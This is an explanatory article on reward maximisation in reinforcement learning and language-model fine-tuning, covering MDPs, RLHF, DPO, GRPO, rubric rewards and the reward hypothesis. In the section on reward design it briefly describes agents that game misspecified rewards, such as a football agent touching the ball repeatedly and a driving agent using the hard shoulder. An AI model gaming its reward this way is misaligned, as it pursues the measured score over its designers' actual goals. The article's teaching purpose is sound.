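# Reward maximisation as a framework for AI decision-making, and its assumptions

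## How reward maximisation works

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trial and error. The designer supplies a rule that scores the system's behaviour with a number, called the reward, rather than specifying the right behaviour directly. A learning algorithm then adjusts the system to make the sum of its rewards as large as possible on average. Engineers have applied reinforcement learning to board games, robots and online advertising, and they use a version of it, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to fine-tune language models.

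Operations researchers developed much of the mathematics of reward maximisation in the 1950s, for decisions made in sequence. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats reward maximisation as an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility. The approach appeals to designers because, as Sorg (2011) points out in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, they rarely know the best behaviour in a form they could program directly, and often find it easier to specify what counts as a good result and let the machine compute how to achieve it. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes a broader claim in his reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward received over time.

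### Agent and environment

The model divides the world into an *agent*, which selects actions, and an *environment*, which is everything else. At each time step the agent receives a description of the current situation, the *state*, and selects an *action*. The environment then produces a reward and a new state. In chess, the state is the position, an action is a legal move, and the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any move that doesn't end the game. The *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to select an action in each state, and π(a|s) is the probability that it selects action a in state s.

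In this framework, the environment includes everything the agent cannot change at will. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore part of the environment, and so is the mechanism that computes the reward, even if it is inside the robot. Sorg adds that in practice the reward rarely comes from an outside critic, since designers build the critic along with the rest of the machine.

The standard formal version is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, define as a tuple of four things:

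M = (S, A, P, r)

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a) is the reward for taking that action in that state. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. For example, the positions of the pieces on a chessboard are not enough, because the right to castle depends on whether the king has moved before. The Markov property holds once the state also includes that fact and a few others like it.

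Real agents often see only part of the state. A robot in a maze sees the corridor in front of it, and two corridors can look alike. A partially observable version of the model covers such cases, and in it the agent must remember what it has seen. Murphy warns that solving this version exactly is computationally very hard, so practitioners approximate the solution.

### Adding up reward over time

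A single reward rates a single step. The quantity to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards from now on, usually with later ones shrunk:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives three steps from now is multiplied by γ³.

Suppose an agent can take either 5 points now and nothing afterwards, or 1 point at every step forever, starting now. The first option has a return of 5 whatever the discount factor γ is. The second has a return of G = 1 + γ + γ² + …, where the terms after the first are the same series multiplied by γ. So G = 1 + γG, which gives G = 1/(1 − γ) for any γ below 1. This equals 5 when γ is 0.8, so an agent that maximises return takes the 5 points if γ is lower than 0.8 and the 1 point per step if γ is higher.

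| Discount factor | The stream, term by term | Total for ever | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 + … | 3.33 | 5 points now |
| 0.8 | 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … | 5 | a tie |
| 0.9 | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … | 10 | the stream |

With a discount factor of 0.7, the stream's total never exceeds 3.33. At 0.9, it overtakes the 5 points at the seventh reward, when it reaches 5.22. Only the discount factor differs between the rows. This is why Murphy makes the designer responsible for choosing the discount factor as well as designing the reward function. Both have to reflect the behaviour the designer wants.

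In Murphy's account, discounting keeps endless sums finite, provided the rewards are bounded, and gives more weight to near rewards, which generally leads agents to reach their goals sooner. With a discount factor of 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Murphy also interprets the discount factor, γ, as a chance of survival, so that discounting amounts to assuming that the interaction stops at each step with probability 1 − γ. A discount factor of 0.8 then means a one-in-five chance of stopping at each step, so a stream of 1 point per step yields five points on average and is worth the same as an immediate 5 points.

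Belomestny and colleagues also describe two objectives without discounting. One sums the rewards over a fixed number of steps, and the other takes the long-run average reward per step. The choice of objective can also change which option is better. The single reward of 5 points beats the stream of 1 point per step over four steps but loses to it over six. On the long-run average, the stream scores 1 and the single reward scores 0, because a single reward averaged over endless steps approaches zero.

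### Values and the Bellman equation

To choose well, an agent needs an estimate of the rewards that will follow. The *value function* V^π(s) provides this estimate as the expected return from state s onwards if policy π selects every action. "Expected" means averaged over the randomness in both the environment and the policy, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A related function, Q^π(s, a), gives the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π.

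The value of a state equals the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. This relation is the *Bellman equation*. For a given policy it reads:

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) V^π(s′) ]

The outer sum averages over the actions that the policy might select, the inner one over the states that might follow. For the best possible policy, a maximum over actions takes the place of the average:

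V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) V*(s′) ]

The equation G = 1 + γG above is a simple Bellman equation. As an MDP, the example has three states: Start, Stream and End. From Start, one action gives a reward of 5 and leads to End, where every later reward is 0. The other gives a reward of 1 and leads to Stream, which gives 1 per step and leads back to itself. So V*(End) = 0 and V*(Stream) = 1/(1 − γ). V*(Start) is the larger of 5 + γ × 0 and 1 + γ/(1 − γ), which simplify to 5 and 1/(1 − γ). At a discount factor of 0.9, these values are 5 and 10. The optimal policy chooses the action with the higher value, which here is the one that leads to Stream.

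For the discounted return, the Markov property greatly narrows the search for an optimal policy. Belomestny and colleagues note that there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so policies that use the whole history can do no better.

When P and r are known, a computer can find V* by *value iteration*. It starts from a guess, such as zero for every state, and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. For the state Stream with a discount factor of 0.9, the estimates are 0, 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on towards 10, and the error shrinks by a tenth each round. In general, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. But a state made up of many variables has more possible combinations than any table can hold, and in most applications nobody knows P.

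### How reward changes behaviour

When no model of the environment is available, learning algorithms use experience instead. Some, such as *temporal-difference learning*, estimate values from samples. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, temporal-difference learning moves the estimate V(s) a little towards r + γV(s′), and over many steps the estimates come to approximate the values that the Bellman equation defines. *Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy directly, and developers use such methods to fine-tune language models.

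In a policy-gradient method the policy has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The agent acts for a while, with some randomness, and the algorithm records which actions it took and what return followed. Actions followed by a higher return than expected become more probable, and actions followed by a lower one become less probable. In symbols, each recorded action changes the parameters in proportion to

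(G − b) ∇ log π(a|s)

The right-hand factor is the direction to move the parameters to make action a more probable in state s. The left-hand factor sets the size and sign of the move. G is the return that followed the action, and b is a *baseline*, usually an estimate of V(s). Researchers call the expected difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), the *advantage* of the action.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the same choice offers a return of 5 from the 5 points and 10 from the stream. The policy initially picks each option half the time, so the baseline is 7.5. It gives each option a score, initially zero, and calculates the option's probability by exponentiating its score and dividing by the sum of both exponentials. If the agent picks the stream, its return is 2.5 above the baseline. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update raises the stream's score by 0.1 × 2.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 and lowers the other score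 by the same amount, which increases the probability of picking the stream from 0.50 to about 0.56. If the agent picks the 5 points instead, its return is 2.5 below the baseline, and the update changes both scores in the same way. Repeated updates move the probability of picking the stream towards 1.

Without the baseline, picking the 5 points would make that option *more* likely next time, because 5 is positive. The average update would be the same, since a return of 10 produces a larger update than a return of 5, but individual updates would vary more around that average. Murphy identifies this variation as the main weakness of policy-gradient methods, and it can make them slow. The methods provably converge for many common kinds of policy, but only to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve.

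In these formulas, the reward multiplies the change to the parameters. The policy takes in a state and outputs action probabilities, and it does not need the reward as an input. The returns provide information only about what the agent has tried, so algorithms keep some randomness in the choice of actions to occasionally try options that currently look worse.

### Stating the task and guiding the learning

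Sorg observes that in standard practice, one reward function serves two purposes. The designer uses it to specify the task and judge the agent, and the algorithm uses it to guide learning. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) adopts this distinction and compares the guidance to bread crumbs that lead the agent to a solution.

A reward that states the task exactly can still be hard to learn from. In chess, such a reward would be given only for winning, so it arrives once a game, after dozens of moves. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) explains that when rewards are this sparse, the agent may take a very long time to come across one, and when it does, the long sequence of actions makes it hard to tell which of them earned the reward. Sorg suggests that it might help to also reward capturing the opposing queen, even though that is not the designer's goal.

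A reward added for guidance can change the task, however. Murphy gives the case of a football-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it and let go, over and over, in place of trying to win. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one form of bonus avoids this. The designer picks any function Φ that scores states by how promising they look, and adds

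F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. Let Φ be 1 when the player touches the ball and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.9. Touching the ball earns 0.9. Letting go costs 1, one step later, which discounting turns into 0.9. The loop earns nothing. Along any path the bonuses cancel in this way, up to a constant that depends only on where the agent started, so the best policy for the original reward remains the best.

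Sorg proposes using two reward functions instead of one: a *designer reward* for evaluating the agent and an *agent reward* for guiding its learning. The designer looks for the agent reward that leads to the highest score on the designer reward. Using a separate agent reward helps only when the agent's planning or model of the world is limited, since an agent that could maximise perfectly would do best with the designer reward itself. For instance, an agent with too little capacity to plan can benefit from a bonus for visiting places where its knowledge is uncertain. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents an algorithm that improves the agent reward while the agent runs. Sorg reports that in several test environments it produced better agents than using the designer reward directly. He assumes throughout that designers understand their own preferences,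 but admits that in practice they often do not. For example, a driving agent will use the hard shoulder if nobody thought to penalise doing so.

### What the model takes for granted

Each part of the equation for V* carries an assumption. The function r returns a single number, so everything that matters about driving a car, from arriving on time to not crashing, has to be measured on one scale. That number, r(s, a), depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Neither r nor P changes over time, so the same action in the same state earns the same reward, with the same odds for what follows, on the first day and on the thousandth. The equation values possible returns only by their expectation, which makes a certain 5 points exactly as good as a coin toss between 0 and 10. Finally, it takes a maximum, so an optimal policy selects the action with the highest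 value in every state, even when the next best is almost as good.

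## How language models are fine-tuned with rewards

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, the text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. When developers fine-tune a model, though, they usually give one reward for the whole response. Most of the mathematics therefore treats the prompt as the state and the complete response as a single action, so there are no later rewards to discount or add up.

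Developers first pretrain a language model to predict a huge body of text, then usually train it to imitate example responses (supervised fine-tuning). After that, they let it write its own responses and reward them.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Nobody knows how to write, by hand, a function that scores how helpful a paragraph is, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the function from people's judgements. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person prefers, then fine-tune the language model to score well on it (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*). Christiano and colleagues learned rewards from pairwise preferences in 2017, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, and by 2022 both OpenAI and Anthropic had used it on their assistants.

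An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model reads the prompt with one response and outputs a single number, r. To connect these numbers with the annotators' choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference, written σ(r_A − r_B). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss for that pair is 0.31. If it scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is almost three times as strong.

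The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt would not change any prediction, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. The formula also assumes that everyone's choices reflect the same score for each response, which is doubtful where people disagree.

### Maximising with a penalty

In the second stage, the language model writes responses to a set of prompts and the reward model scores them. A policy-gradient method, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

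If the only objective were to maximise expected reward, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response to each prompt. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They cite earlier experiments in translation, summarisation, story generation and several other tasks in which reward maximisation made text less fluent and less varied. Even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would not prevent this, because the optimal policy would still answer every request for a poem with the same poem. They concede that for translation or summarisation a user may want only the best output, but a model that keeps a spread of answers also provides some measure of its uncertainty.

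The usual remedy is a KL penalty. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model π_ref, and maximise

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to all responses, and it grows as the policy assigns more probability to responses that are rare under the reference model. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for a given divergence.

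This objective has an exact optimum:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Substituting this for r(y) in J makes the π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π, π\*)

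The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so no policy does better than π\*.

For example, a prompt might have two possible responses. The worse one has a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.9 under the reference model, and the better one has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1. At β = 1, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27, which add up to 1.17, so the better response's probability rises from 0.1 to about 0.23. At β = 0.25, its weight is 0.1 × e⁴ ≈ 5.46 and the total is 6.36, so its probability rises to about 0.86.

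| β | Factor by which its odds rise | Probability of the better response | J at the optimum | J if the policy always gives the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.16 | −1.30 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 86% | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 0.77 | 0.77 |

At β = 1, a policy that always gave the better response would score far below the unchanged reference model, which scores 0.1. Maximising the penalised objective shifts the reference distribution towards responses with higher rewards. Two responses with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities, a response that the reference model never gives stays at probability zero, and every other response keeps some probability, however low its reward.

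Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, the rule for revising a belief given evidence. The reference model is the prior belief about which text to write, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the tuned model approximates the updated belief. From this they argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They point out that maximising reward without the KL term makes models degenerate, while methods that minimise a divergence but are not reinforcement learning work about as well. One can still write J as an expected reward by including the penalty in the reward, but that reward depends on the policy's probabilities, unlike any r(s, a) in an MDP.

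Korbak and colleagues' argument is strongest when β is large. In the bottom row of the table, where β is small, tilting and maximising are nearly the same. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained with a coefficient of 0.1, but its algorithm rescales the rewards, so the row is only a rough guide to that case. Training also may not reach the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reported that explicit penalties often made little difference compared with stopping once the policy had moved a set distance from the reference model. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why expected reward grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF runs at Anthropic.

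### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same formula in reverse. The equation for r(y) above expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities. Its last term, β log Z, is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference:

r_A − r_B = β [ log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B)) ]

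Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of an annotator's choice in terms of the language model alone. Developers can then train the language model on the recorded pairs with the same loss they would have used for a reward model. They don't need a separate reward model or new responses from the language model during training.

In the two-response example at β = 0.25, the better response becomes 8.6 times as likely as before and the worse one 0.16 times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios differ by 4, and multiplying that by β gives the reward difference of 1. If annotators preferred the better response in 73% of comparisons, DPO would therefore produce it with the same 86% probability as RLHF, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

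So DPO keeps the assumptions of RLHF. Each response still has one score, the gap between two scores still determines how often people prefer one response to the other, and the target is still the tilted reference distribution. But DPO behaves differently on limited data. Most pairs occur once, with one recorded winner. The loss on such a pair always falls as the gap widens, so at any β it pushes the loser's probability relative to the winner's towards zero. This makes it important to choose when to stop training, and *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that stopping early mattered for good results.

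For Olmo 3's reasoning models, the preference in each pair depended on which model wrote the response, and no person compared the two. The chosen response came from Qwen3 32B, which has 32 billion parameters, and the rejected one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Training Olmo 3 to imitate the larger model's responses made it worse, because it had already learned what it could from imitation, but training it to prefer those same responses to much weaker ones helped. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 rose from 57.6% to 62.7% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, though it fell from 77.9% to 75.9% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The score that DPO learns implicitly from such pairs measures what distinguishes a strong model's text from a weak one's, and it reflects human approval only to the extent that approval correlates with that difference.

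Preference pairs can also fix a single fault. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports that long training on extended tasks left the team's small models prone to repeating themselves in loops. The team collected preference pairs from the models' own looping outputs and briefly trained the models on them with a related method.

### Rewards that a program can check

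For mathematics and code, developers can often do without human preferences. A program compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes adding it after DPO, using school and competition mathematics problems and prompts with checkable constraints. Olmo 3 extended this to about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, and another language model judged the responses that no program could check.

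PPO trains a second network, the value model, to supply the baseline for the policy gradient. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) contrasts this with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which dispenses with the value model and estimates advantages from several responses to the same prompt. For each response i,

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

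Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem and two are right. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1.

| Right answers out of four | Mean reward | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
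| 4 | 1 | 0 | (none) |

When all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group takes as much computation as any other, but its rewards don't change the model. Such uniform groups become common as a model improves. With groups of eight, a model that solves a problem half the time produces a uniform group in under 1% of cases, compared with 43% at a success rate of 90% and 92% at a success rate of 99%.

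Olmo 3's developers discard groups of answers that all received the same reward, and draw new groups until the batch is full. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that DAPO, a method of this type, needed three to six times as many samples per batch as the alternatives.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a faulty step in a solution that ends correctly is reinforced as much as the sound steps. It also limits how far one batch of responses can move the policy. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* sets the limits so that a token in a successful response is not reinforced further once its probability has risen by 28%, nor is one in an unsuccessful response penalised further after a 20% fall.

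*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* also measured how such training changes a model's distribution of answers. It tested Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024, before and after GRPO on mathematics problems. On the training problems, the share that the model solved on the first try rose from 9.9% to 26.1%, while the share that it solved at least once in 256 tries fell slightly, from 67.2% to 66.3%. On separate test problems, the first share rose from 10.2% to 25.1% and the second fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. GRPO made answers that the model could already produce much more frequent, but added hardly any solutions to problems outside its reach. This fits the picture of a tilt, although some of the successes in 256 tries may be lucky guesses.

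The result comes from a model that was small and briefly trained by present standards. Olmo 3's developers later extended the reinforcement learning of their 32-billion-parameter model from 750 steps to 2,300, and its performance had not levelled off when their computing budget ran out. Higher scores on ordinary tests do not show whether training found new solutions or only made old ones more reliable, since either would raise the scores.

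### Rubrics and written verdicts

A program cannot check a research plan or a letter of condolence. Instead, a language model can score each response against a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) computes the rubric reward as the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and a report meets the first and the last, its rubric reward is 4/6, or 0.67. The training adds smaller rewards for the right format, sound citations and enough use of the search tool.

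Language models often write the rubrics too. In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), the model must write five to seven specific, observable items for each query. Each item must fall under one of five headings, such as completeness or citation quality, and is marked critical, important or nice to have. The rubrics stay fixed during training. *PaperGym* (2026) trains models to write research plans and grades the plans with a frozen copy of the model being trained. The copy is given the rubric and a reference answer, and it answers yes or no for each criterion.

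A rubric reward can take many values, so ties within a group are rarer than with pass-or-fail rewards. But it relies on someone's judgement both to choose the criteria and to grade the responses. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) addresses the grading by training the grader with verifiable rewards. Several frontier models score a set of sample responses, and the grader earns reward for matching their median score on each criterion in a valid format. This makes the grader consistent with stronger models, but doesn't ensure that those models grade well.

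A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives a score or verdict, whereas the scalar reward model of classical RLHF outputs only a number. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says that the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models with generative ones for tasks that are hard to verify. The language model that writes the responses also grades them under rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves it at both. DeepSeek reports that this produces robust scores from only a small set of human annotations. That is the developer's own assessment, and a model that grades its own responses may miss the errors it makes when writing them.

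Generative reward models can also reach correct verdicts through flawed critiques. Developers commonly train these models on pairs of responses and reward them for naming the one that people preferred, so a guess is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the models' critiques with human ones and found that roughly 20 to 30% of correct verdicts rested on flawed critiques, rising to 44% for one 7-billion-parameter model. It found almost no such mismatch in mathematics, where a wrong method seldom leads to the right number. The percentages are approximate because a language model compared the critiques. On 49 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the best versions of the method agreed with their labels about nine times in ten.

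Wang and colleagues' remedy is to add a bonus to the reward for a correct verdict when the critique makes the same central points as a human critic. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) refines this bonus by using a second model to list the points that a good critique should cover and label each as matched, missing or incorrect. The quality score is 2m / (2m + u + 2e), where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points, so a critique that gets three points right, omits one and misstates one scores 0.67. Only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs had human critiques, and the second model extended their criteria to the rest. When every verdict in a group is wrong, the model revises one of the critiques using the labels but without seeing the right verdict. If the new verdict is correct, the revised critique replaces the original, which gives the model a contrast within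 the group to learn from. Li and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on seven benchmarks.

### Combining several rewards in one model

Developers have recently used these rewards together, often in separate copies of a model. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five copies of its largest model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following combined with abstaining when appropriate. A verifier scored the outcome in each domain. The team then merged the five copies' weights into one model. The merge took a few minutes and kept most of the gains, and the team closed the remaining gaps with supervised fine-tuning.

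DeepSeek also trains specialists with GRPO, including versions with different penalties on length for different levels of reasoning effort. It then has a single student model write responses and adjusts the student's token probabilities towards those of more than ten specialists, by minimising

Σ w_i · KL(π, π_i)

where π_i is a specialist and w_i its weight. This stage replaced the mixed round of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had used for the previous version. No reward appears in the expression, but its form is familiar. Maximising penalised reward was equivalent to minimising KL(π, π\*), and here the specialists stand where the tilted distribution π\* stood. The rewards reach the final model only through what they did to its teachers.

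## Can every goal be written as a reward?

All of these training methods assume that what developers want can be expressed as a reward. Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis makes that assumption explicit and extends it to every goal. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where a scalar is a single number. The claim is only that a suitable reward exists, not that anyone can find it or that an agent could learn from it.

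People often confuse the reward hypothesis, which says that every goal can be written as a reward, with a later hypothesis about what produces intelligence. "Reward is enough" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, argues that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would need perception to tell clean dishes from dirty ones, memory to find them, and some social skill to get children to make less mess.

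The reward hypothesis and the claim that reward is enough for intelligence could each be true without the other. Every goal might correspond to some reward even if maximising reward were a hopeless way to build an intelligent machine. Or a simple reward might be enough to produce intelligence even if some goals have no matching reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) connects the two claims through John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If that definition is right and all goals can be written as rewards, then solving reinforcement learning is sufficient for building AI. McGill University lecture slides on the 2021 article *Reward is Enough* suggest "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a better slogan. This slogan does not depend on the reward hypothesis, because it leaves open how to write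 the goals down.

### Goals as preferences

Bowling and colleagues worked out the exact conditions under which Sutton's hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a preference about what happens. A *history* is the record of an agent's observations and actions. Since both the environment and the agent can behave randomly, a policy produces a probability distribution over histories, such as a 90% chance of a journey that ends on time and a 10% chance of one that ends in a breakdown. For two distributions A and B, A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means they are equally good. These preferences do not depend on the environment, which only determines which distributions the agent can produce.

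One policy is at least as good as another if the distribution of histories it produces is at least as good at every history length beyond some point. This definition also covers goals that have no deadline. The reward r(o, a) and discount γ(o, a) at each step depend on the latest observation and action. A discount below 1 at every step gives the usual discounted return, a discount of 1 gives total or average reward, and a discount of 0 marks the end of an episode. A reward captures a goal if it ranks all policies in the same order as the preferences do, so agreeing only on the best policy is not enough.

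### Four axioms and a utility

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some number.

*Completeness* requires being able to compare every pair of options. Someone offered an apple or a banana, for example, must either prefer one or like them equally.

*Transitivity* rules out cycles. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice also prefers tea to juice.

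*Independence* means that an outcome shared by two gambles doesn't affect which one a person prefers. Suppose two coins have the same chance of landing heads. The first gives an apple on heads, the second gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. A person who prefers apples to bananas must prefer the first coin, whatever the chance of heads.

Most people prefer £20 to £10, and £10 to being hit by a car. *Continuity* requires that at some chance of being hit, perhaps a tiny one, a gamble between £20 and the accident is exactly as good to them as a certain £10. People who cross a busy road to save money at a cheaper shop accept a gamble of this kind.

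Under the utility theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a *utility function* u that gives a higher number to whatever is preferred and gives every gamble the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows how to construct one. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. Any other outcome is matched to a gamble between those two that is exactly as good, and its utility is the gamble's probability of the best outcome. If chocolate is the best and an apple the worst, and a banana is exactly as good as a 60% chance of chocolate with an apple otherwise, the banana's utility is 0.6. A certain banana is therefore better than a fair coin toss between chocolate and an apple, which has a utility of 0.5. The scale is arbitrary, since adding a constant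 to every utility or multiplying them all by a positive number changes no preference.

### From utility to reward

These four axioms already give a reward, provided that it may depend on the whole history. After history h, let the reward for the next step t be the amount that the step adds to utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history h followed by t. Summing these rewards cancels every intermediate term and leaves the utility of the complete history, minus a constant.

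Someone might prefer chocolate to a banana, but after eating chocolate prefer a banana to more chocolate. Their utility could be 0 for eating nothing, 2 for a banana, 3 for chocolate, 4 for chocolate twice, and 5 for chocolate followed by a banana. The reward is then 3 for the first chocolate, 1 for a second, and 2 for a banana after chocolate. These rewards add up to the right totals, but the reward for a piece of chocolate depends on what the person ate before. Bowling and colleagues point out that for longer histories, such a reward requires a complete memory of the past and may be impossible for any limited agent or observer to compute.

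To get a Markov reward, which depends on the latest step alone, they add a fifth axiom called *temporal γ-indifference*. Write t·A for step t followed by A. For each step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A

Both sides are gambles. Let t be a day of waiting, A a concert and B a film. When γ(t) is 1, each gamble is a fair coin toss. The left-hand one gives either a wait and then the concert, or the film at once. The right-hand one swaps the concert and the film. The chances of waiting, of the concert and of the film are the same in both, so the gambles differ only in which event the wait delays. The axiom requires the person to be indifferent between them.

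In terms of utilities, the axiom simplifies to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the same step in front of two prospects can therefore shrink the difference between them but never reverse it. For instance, suppose the concert is worth 10, the film 4 and a day's wait −1, with γ(t) = 0.5. Waiting for the concert is then worth −1 + 5 = 4 and waiting for the film −1 + 2 = 1, so the gap has halved from 6 to 3. With weights of ⅔ and ⅓, the left-hand gamble is worth ⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 4 = 4 and the right-hand one ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 10 = 4, so the two are equal, as the axiom requires.

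The reward follows almost at once. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and define r(t) as the utility of step t alone. For any history h that follows t, the equation becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Applying the formula repeatedly to three steps gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), which is the ordinary discounted return when γ is the same at every step. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, that preferences defined by any reward and discount of this form satisfy the five axioms. Together, the two results give their *Markov reward theorem*, that preferences can be expressed by a Markov reward if and only if they satisfy the five axioms.

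### Chocolate, then banana

The person who likes a banana after chocolate satisfies the first four axioms, since the utilities above represent those preferences. But no Markov reward fits those preferences. By the recursion, chocolate followed by chocolate is worth r(chocolate) + γ(chocolate) r(chocolate), and chocolate followed by a banana is worth r(chocolate) + γ(chocolate) r(banana). The discount γ(chocolate) must be positive, because a discount of 0 would make the person indifferent to everything after the chocolate. For the banana to be the better second course, r(banana) must then exceed r(chocolate). But this person prefers chocolate when starting from nothing, which requires the opposite.

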